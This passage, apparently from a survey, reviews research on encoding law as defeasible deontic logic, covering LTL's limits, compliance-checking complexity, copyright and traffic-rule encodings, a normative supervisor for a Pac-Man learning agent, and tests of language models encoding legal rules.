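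His example is a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

An organisation with no court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the breach of collecting it, but the organisation never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all of them agreed. He called this only a "pseudo empirical validation" because a true one would need a court ruling or something equally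 authoritative.

To put the act into LTL, he let *A* stand for collecting personal information, *B* for destroying it, *C* for a court order and *D* for collecting medical information. He read a prohibition as "never" and a permission as "at some time", and defined a temporal version of the ⊗ operator for compensation:

- ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- C → F A
- G ¬A → G ¬D
- F A → F D

The organisation's conduct satisfies all four formulas. The first holds because the destruction compensates for the collection, and the second because there is no court order. The third prohibits collecting medical information only for organisations that never collect personal information, and this one has collected it. The fourth holds because the organisation collects both. A checker using these formulas would pass conduct that every lawyer consulted thought illegal.

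Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lies in the translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will happen at some time", so a translation that treats them alike is bound to fail. They wrote three ordinary LTL formulas that sort every possible course of events into fully compliant, weakly compliant and violating. The violating formula is:

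- F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

It covers any course of events in which someone without a court order at the time either collects medical information, or collects personal information and never destroys it. The organisation's conduct fits this description, so LTL gives the right answer.

The reply is correct that LTL can represent the scenario, but Governatori had already conceded this in his paper, writing that the example defeats only one particular formalisation. He objected to the alternative because people must work out which norms apply and which courses of events violate them before they can write the formulas. The violating formula, for example, never mentions permission, because people had already worked out that permission to collect medical information under this act depends on a court order.

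In defeasible deontic logic, the third section can stay as a prohibition with an exception that applies when collecting personal information is permitted. The reasoner finds no such permission in this case and keeps the prohibition. If parliament later let people collect personal information with the subject's consent, the encoder would add that permission and rank it above the prohibition, and the exception for medical information would follow. In LTL, the encoder would have to change the formulas wherever the court order appears. The dispute is therefore more about whether the encoder or the software does the legal reasoning than about what LTL can express.

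Governatori also traced the problem to a cause that is not specific to LTL. Many logics count an act as permitted if it occurs in at least one acceptable state. If a compensated violation leaves the world in an acceptable state, the violation itself appears permitted. Standard deontic logic, which relies on ideal worlds, has the same problem, and he conjectured that any logic that defines permission this way would too.

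Governatori and Hashmi (2015) made the same argument about business processes in *No Time for Compliance*. In a later talk, announced in ACSW's *Professor Guido Governatori*, Governatori argued without qualification that temporal logic is unsuitable for modelling real norms.

### Why checking a whole process is hard

SPINdle reasons in linear time over one fixed set of facts, but a process check has to repeat that reasoning for every trace. In *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard* (2015), Colombo Tosatto, Kelsen and Governatori proved that this makes the overall problem intractable in general, even in a simplified version where processes have no loops and only properly nested branches, and duties have a trigger and a deadline but no compensation.

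The proof for full compliance turns any formula of propositional logic into a process. For each letter in the formula, the process offers a choice between a task that makes the letter true and one that makes it false. A final task, "test", triggers a duty to make the whole formula true. Every run corresponds to a row of the formula's truth table, and every row corresponds to at least one run. The process is therefore fully compliant exactly when the formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true in every row.

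Recognising tautologies is coNP-complete, so checking full compliance is at least as hard, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. A formula with 30 letters gives a process of 61 tasks but a truth table with more than a billion rows. Deciding whether a process has at least one compliant trace is NP-complete. The proof uses the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to determine whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once.

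This is consistent with the fast reasoning because, as Colombo Tosatto and colleagues explain, Regorous's algorithm checks a single trace in polynomial time, but the number of traces can grow exponentially with the size of the process. The telecommunications trial was feasible because its processes were modest in size. The largest had eleven two-way decisions and one three-way decision, which allow at most 6,144 combinations of choices, ignoring loops. Each further two-way decision could double that number. Parallel tasks also increase the number of traces, because they can occur in different orders.

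Governatori had earlier published a faster method with Hoffmann and Weber. It runs in polynomial time but only approximates the answer, because it loses information where alternative branches rejoin and ignores the different orders in which parallel tasks can run. Using LTL instead would not make the problem easier, since checking a model against LTL formulas is PSPACE-complete, and problems in that class are generally believed to be even harder.

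Later papers identify more precisely what makes compliance hard to check. *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (2020) gives a polynomial-time method for loop-free, properly nested processes if each trigger, deadline and requirement is a single statement or its negation. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) shows that if the requirement can be a complex formula, checking full compliance is coNP-complete even for an obligation with no conditions attached. The difficulty therefore depends heavily on how the encoder writes the rules. A duty to "acknowledge the complaint" fits the polynomial-time case, but one that combines many alternatives may not.

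## Experiments with legal coders, vehicles, learning agents and language models

An encoder's choices affect running time, and they can also make two people's encodings of the same section give different answers. Alice Witt, Anna Huggins, Governatori and Joshua Buckley tested how far encodings agree and presented the experiment at ICAIL in *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (2021). *Encoding legislation* (2023), by Witt, Huggins and colleagues, gives a fuller account and adds a method for encoding statutes.

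### Three people encode the Copyright Act

Three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act in Turnip, a programming language that implements defeasible deontic logic. They worked over two weeks in late 2020, with up to 7.5 hours for each week's sections. In the first week they worked alone on four exceptions to infringement, including fair dealing for research or study. In the second week they met for two hours to agree on a list of terms, then worked alone on three other sections, which cover what copyright protects and what infringes it.

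A program compared the encodings in pairs. It divided the number of terms that two coders shared by the average number they used, and did the same for rules. The researchers then cleaned up the encodings, for example by standardising capitals and tenses and repairing rules that could not run, and compared them again.

| Average agreement between coders | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.3% | 57.6% |
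| Terms, after clean-up | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rules, after clean-up | 16.9% | 38.7% |

The rise from 4 to 58 per cent is in agreement on terms, although the paper's introduction presents it as agreement on rules. Agreeing on a vocabulary gave the coders little beyond shared terms. Even after the clean-up, they shared well under half of their rules.

The coders differed in how much detail they encoded. For the research exception, one coder used a single term for "research or study" where another used eight, with separate terms for works by people who lecture and people who teach. The coders also structured rules differently. The owner of copyright in a literary work, "other than a computer program", has the exclusive right to rent it out commercially in a sound recording. One coder made "not a computer program" a condition of the rule, while another wrote a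 general rule, an exception for computer programs and a priority between them.

Witt and colleagues accept both versions as valid and find the first simpler. Read strictly, though, the two versions can give different answers. If nobody has established whether a work is a computer program, the right does not follow under the first version, because the rule lacks a premise, but it does follow under the second, because the exception lacks its premise. The agreement score compares wording, so it cannot distinguish a difference like this from a harmless one.

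The experiment had only three coders and no control group. Because the sections changed between weeks, familiarity with the text cannot explain the improvement, but the second set may have been easier to encode the same way. The experiment also had no answer key, since only a court can settle what a section means. The method therefore adds a second check, "legal alignment", after the technical one. Someone with legal training compares the code with the statute's text, context and purpose, which Australian courts consider when they interpret statutes. This can resolve many ambiguities, but not uncertainty about the facts of a future case.

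A later method tests encodings by their results. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) treats the steps from text to rules as an explanation of the code. In the version presented in Istanbul that September, coders write the rules in a standard that practitioners widely accept, then apply them to relevant scenarios. A scenario with a work of unknown type would show the difference between the two rental rules. Coding is slow, however, and Horner and colleagues cite this experiment as confirming a rate they knew from large projects, where an experienced coder encodes four or five pages a day and burnout is a serious concern.

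### Overtaking in Queensland

Hanif Bhuiyan, Governatori, Andry Rakotonirainy and others encoded Queensland's road rules for automated vehicles, with overtaking as their main case. The rules were written for human drivers and contain exceptions and vague terms. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022) give "approaching traffic", "clear view" and "safely overtake" as examples, and argue that a vehicle can hardly follow such rules without further interpretation.

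The logic handles exceptions well. A ban on overtaking and a permission to overtake with a clear view are encoded as two rules and a priority between them, as in the phone complaint. But the logic does not determine what counts as a clear view. If an encoder sets the threshold at 200 metres and a car pulls out with 180 metres of visible road, the checker reports a violation. With a threshold of 150 metres, it would pass the same manoeuvre, and its reasoning would be equally correct.

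The most extensive test is by Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic rules compliance checking of automated vehicle maneuvers*. Their framework identifies which rules and vague expressions need extra interpretation, then checks a vehicle's behaviour against the interpreted rules. They ran 40 experiments on eight traffic scenarios and judged the framework promising. The abstract describes the scenarios as realistic but does not specify whether the driving data came from a simulator or the road, or what the team compared the framework's verdicts with. The second omission matters more because, if the people who defined a vague expression such as "clear view" also judged the verdicts, a high score would show that the software applied their reading, and a court might read the rule differently.

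After using this kind of reasoning to check manoeuvres, Bhuiyan and Governatori used it to guide the vehicle's own decisions in *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules* (2023), written with Rakotonirainy, Meng Weng Wong and Avishkar Mahajan. An ontology, a structured vocabulary of driving behaviour and surroundings, supplies information that the traffic rules leave out.

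### A supervisor for Pac-Man

In 2021 Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Governatori introduced the "normative supervisor", which applies norms to an agent that has learned its behaviour. The agent learns by reinforcement, meaning that it finds out by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The supervisor sits outside the agent and works at every step:

1. It turns the current situation into facts, such as where the ghosts are in a game of Pac-Man.
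2. It adds the norms, along with rules stating that taking one action excludes taking any other.
3. SPINdle works out which actions the norms prohibit.
4. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent takes whichever remaining one it has learned to value most.
5. If no action complies, a "lesser evil" module scores each one by how much of the norm system it violates. The agent may then choose only among the least bad.

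This requires no model of how the environment behaves, unlike a "shield", a common safety device for learning agents that uses temporal logic and an abstract model of the environment to block unsafe moves.

The test case was "vegan" Pac-Man, in which the norms forbid Pac-Man to eat ghosts, although eating them earns points. Neufeld extended the work alone in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), which also uses the supervisor during training. The agent receives a penalty whenever SPINdle proves that its action is prohibited. Neufeld trained agents for 9,000 games on a five-by-three grid with one ghost and tested them on 1,000 more. Winning earned 500 points, and eating the ghost earned 200.

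| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0 |
| With penalties | No | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| With penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

The filter alone enforced the norm but made the agent play badly, because the agent had learned a strategy that relied on eating ghosts and the filter blocked it only at the last moment. Neufeld compares this to a car that learns only at the gate that it may not cross private land and has to turn back. Penalties taught the agent to plan around the norm, though it still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Combining the filter with penalties worked best on every measure, except that the agent ate one ghost when Pac-Man collided with it at the moment of eating the pellet that makes ghosts edible.

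Neufeld also proved that the size of the penalty does not affect which strategies count as most compliant. Multiplying the penalty by ten multiplies every strategy's expected total penalty by ten, so their ranking stays the same. The designer can therefore choose a penalty of any size if the agent ranks actions by expected penalty and uses the game score only to break ties. If the agent instead adds the two together with a weight, the designer still has to choose a large enough weight.

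Training with penalties loses one of the main strengths of Governatori's logic, its treatment of compensatory obligations. Suppose an agent driving a vehicle must brake, and must swerve if it does not brake. Since it can take only one action at a time, the duty to brake implies that swerving and driving on are both prohibited. The agent then receives the same penalty for either, so it has no reason to prefer swerving. Neufeld suggested penalties that vary with how much of the norm system an action violates, but left open whether an agent could learn from them.

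These were small tests on a simple game, and others have since rebuilt the supervisor with different tools. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) replaces SPINdle with DLV, a solver for answer set programming. Weak constraints are conditions that the solver may break for a penalty, so it can look for the least bad action directly. The agent trained on 250 games and played 1,000 test games. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (March 2026) proposes a complete pipeline for norm-following learners.

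### Language models as encoders

A language model that produces a usable first draft would save a lot of work if a person can encode only a few pages a day. In June 2025 Horner and colleagues tested eight models on the complaint-handling part of the telecommunications code: six from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini) and two from DeepSeek (V3 and R1). They divided the text into 22 snippets and gave each model step-by-step instructions with three worked examples. They compared some of the results with an expert encoding of 52 rules. A generated rule was a full match if its conditions and conclusion both meant the same as those of an expert rule. In the table, precision is the share of generated rules that matched, and recall is the share of expert rules that the model reproduced.

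| Model and set-up | Rules generated | Full matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one snippet at a time | 57 | 36 | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o, one snippet at a time | 47 | 32 | 68.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o, all snippets at once | 36 | 29 | 80.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 44 other snippets | 45 | 36 | 80.0% | 69.2% |

An older system that Governatori built with Mauro Dragoni and others used hand-written parsing rules and reached 58.5 per cent precision and 66.7 per cent recall. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier study counted only 36 expert rules in the same text.

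In this comparison, the models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly. They did worse at making rules work together. The expert always used one term for "resolvable within 15 days", but the models used several, and a reasoner treats each as a separate fact. They also wrote a rule that lets a company close a complaint if it has complied with clause 8.2.1(c). That rule can never apply, because nothing in their version of the clause concludes that the company has complied. The experiment left out the superiority relation because the text rarely needs it, but the complaint clause does, since its two rules otherwise block each other.

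Some of the models' apparent errors were the expert's. The code requires a company to explain its internal priorities to a customer who asks for urgent treatment. Several models encoded this duty, but the expert had omitted it, so the scoring counted the models' rules as wrong. Agreement with an expert is therefore only a rough measure of accuracy. The models agreed with the expert more often than the copyright coders agreed with each other, but the two rates can't be fairly compared because the statutes and matching methods differed and the models had been given examples of the expert's encoding style.

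### ChatGPT and Italian judgments

Governatori's other language-model experiment of 2025 tested whether ChatGPT could find principles of law in judgments. A principle of law is a general statement about how to read the law, which later judges can apply. For *ChatGPT Unveils Its Limits*, Molinari, Amantea and colleagues (2025) took 60 Italian judgments on the rights of same-sex couples and LGBTQIA+ people. Three legal experts marked 682 principles in them, and the software later found four more. In September 2024 the team gave the judgments one by one to the free browser version of ChatGPT and asked it to copy out the principles.

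ChatGPT found 161 of the 686 principles and gave another 45 answers that were wrong, for a precision of 78 per cent and a recall of 23 per cent (the paper's tables swap the two). It tended to return about three principles however many there were. From a judgment with 55, it first returned three, only one of them correct. When the researchers told it to return all 55, it returned ten. Some errors were invented principles that resembled real ones, and in one case it attributed a ruling to the Constitutional Court instead of the Court of Cassation. The paper gives the number of invented principles as 29 in one table and 16 in another.

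The team then asked GPT-4o to write a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, and ran it over the same judgments. The expression found 365 principles, with 87 false hits. The false hits were at least real passages from the judgments, so a lawyer could quickly discard them.

Molinari and colleagues conclude that real intelligence remains uniquely human, but their evidence falls far short of showing this. They tested one chatbot in 2024, mostly with one long prompt that described surface cues such as quotation marks and case numbers. A search pattern handles such cues well, and the pattern that outperformed ChatGPT was itself produced by a language model. The experiment does support a narrower warning, since nothing in the list of plausible principles showed the lawyer that three-quarters were missing.

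### Benchmarks from 2026

Two studies from 2026, neither involving Governatori, tested newer models on similar tasks. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, April 2026) contains 6,232 problems on US taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law. A model can answer directly or translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, for a solver to compute the answer. The eight general-purpose models tested included o3, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

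On the hardest tax calculations, o3 had the best score, 44.4 per cent. On baggage fees, o3 scored 37.8 per cent when it answered directly and 90.8 per cent when it wrote Prolog with worked examples to follow. On immigration appeals, however, the best result came from GPT-5.1 answering directly. Formal rules thus helped most when the task was to apply a fixed schedule of fees, and less when it required weighing several legal criteria. The hard sets contain only 28 to 80 problems each, so the margins of error are wide. All these models date from 2025 and have since been replaced by stronger ones, so the scores don't show what the best systems can do at the end of 2026.

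*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, May 2026) compared encodings by the decisions they lead to, which the copyright experiment had not measured. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each turned ten provisions of EU law into a tree of conditions with a yes-or-no result. Claude Opus 4.6 then matched equivalent conditions across all the trees, its own included, and a solver searched for every combination of facts on which two trees disagreed. About half of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare disagreed on at least one case. Pairs with more matching structure were hardly more likely to agree.

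Some disagreements reflected real disputes about the law. The EU's AI Act bans certain systems that infer race from biometric data, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models read this as exempting any police use, while four others required that the police had acquired the data lawfully. The European Commission and civil-society groups also differ over the clause. Other disagreements came from clear mistakes. Under EU consumer law, a term that the seller drafted in advance counts as not individually negotiated, and a seller who claims otherwise must prove it. Kimi K2.5 required both that the seller had drafted the term in advance and that the seller had failed to prove it was negotiated, which made the consumer's protection too narrow.

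This method needs no answer key, which suits a field where only courts can provide one, but it cannot detect an error that all the models share. The models also received only the text of each article, without the definitions and case law that a lawyer would consult.

### Correct reasoning from wrong premises

In all four groups of experiments, a checker can apply its rules correctly and still reach the wrong answer, because the rules misstate the law or the inputs are factually wrong. Dou and colleagues, who used a solver to run the programs as written, measured this for problems that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed at every attempt. In housing law, with worked examples in the prompt, 97 per cent of the failures came from using the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the most common failure, at 42 per cent, was using the right rule with the wrong facts, such as a taxpayer's filing status.

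Supervised Pac-Man ate one ghost, probably also because of an error of fact, since the ghost was not yet edible when the supervisor checked the move. A vehicle could have a badly chosen threshold for "clear view", and a copyright coder could write a condition that should have been an exception. None of these faults is in the logic, so a faster or more powerful reasoner would not catch them.

Australia's "robodebt" system automatically matched data to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. Witt and colleagues trace its failure to legal errors of this kind, which its designers unintentionally built into the code. The government raised hundreds of thousands of false debts, and the class action over them ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion dollars.
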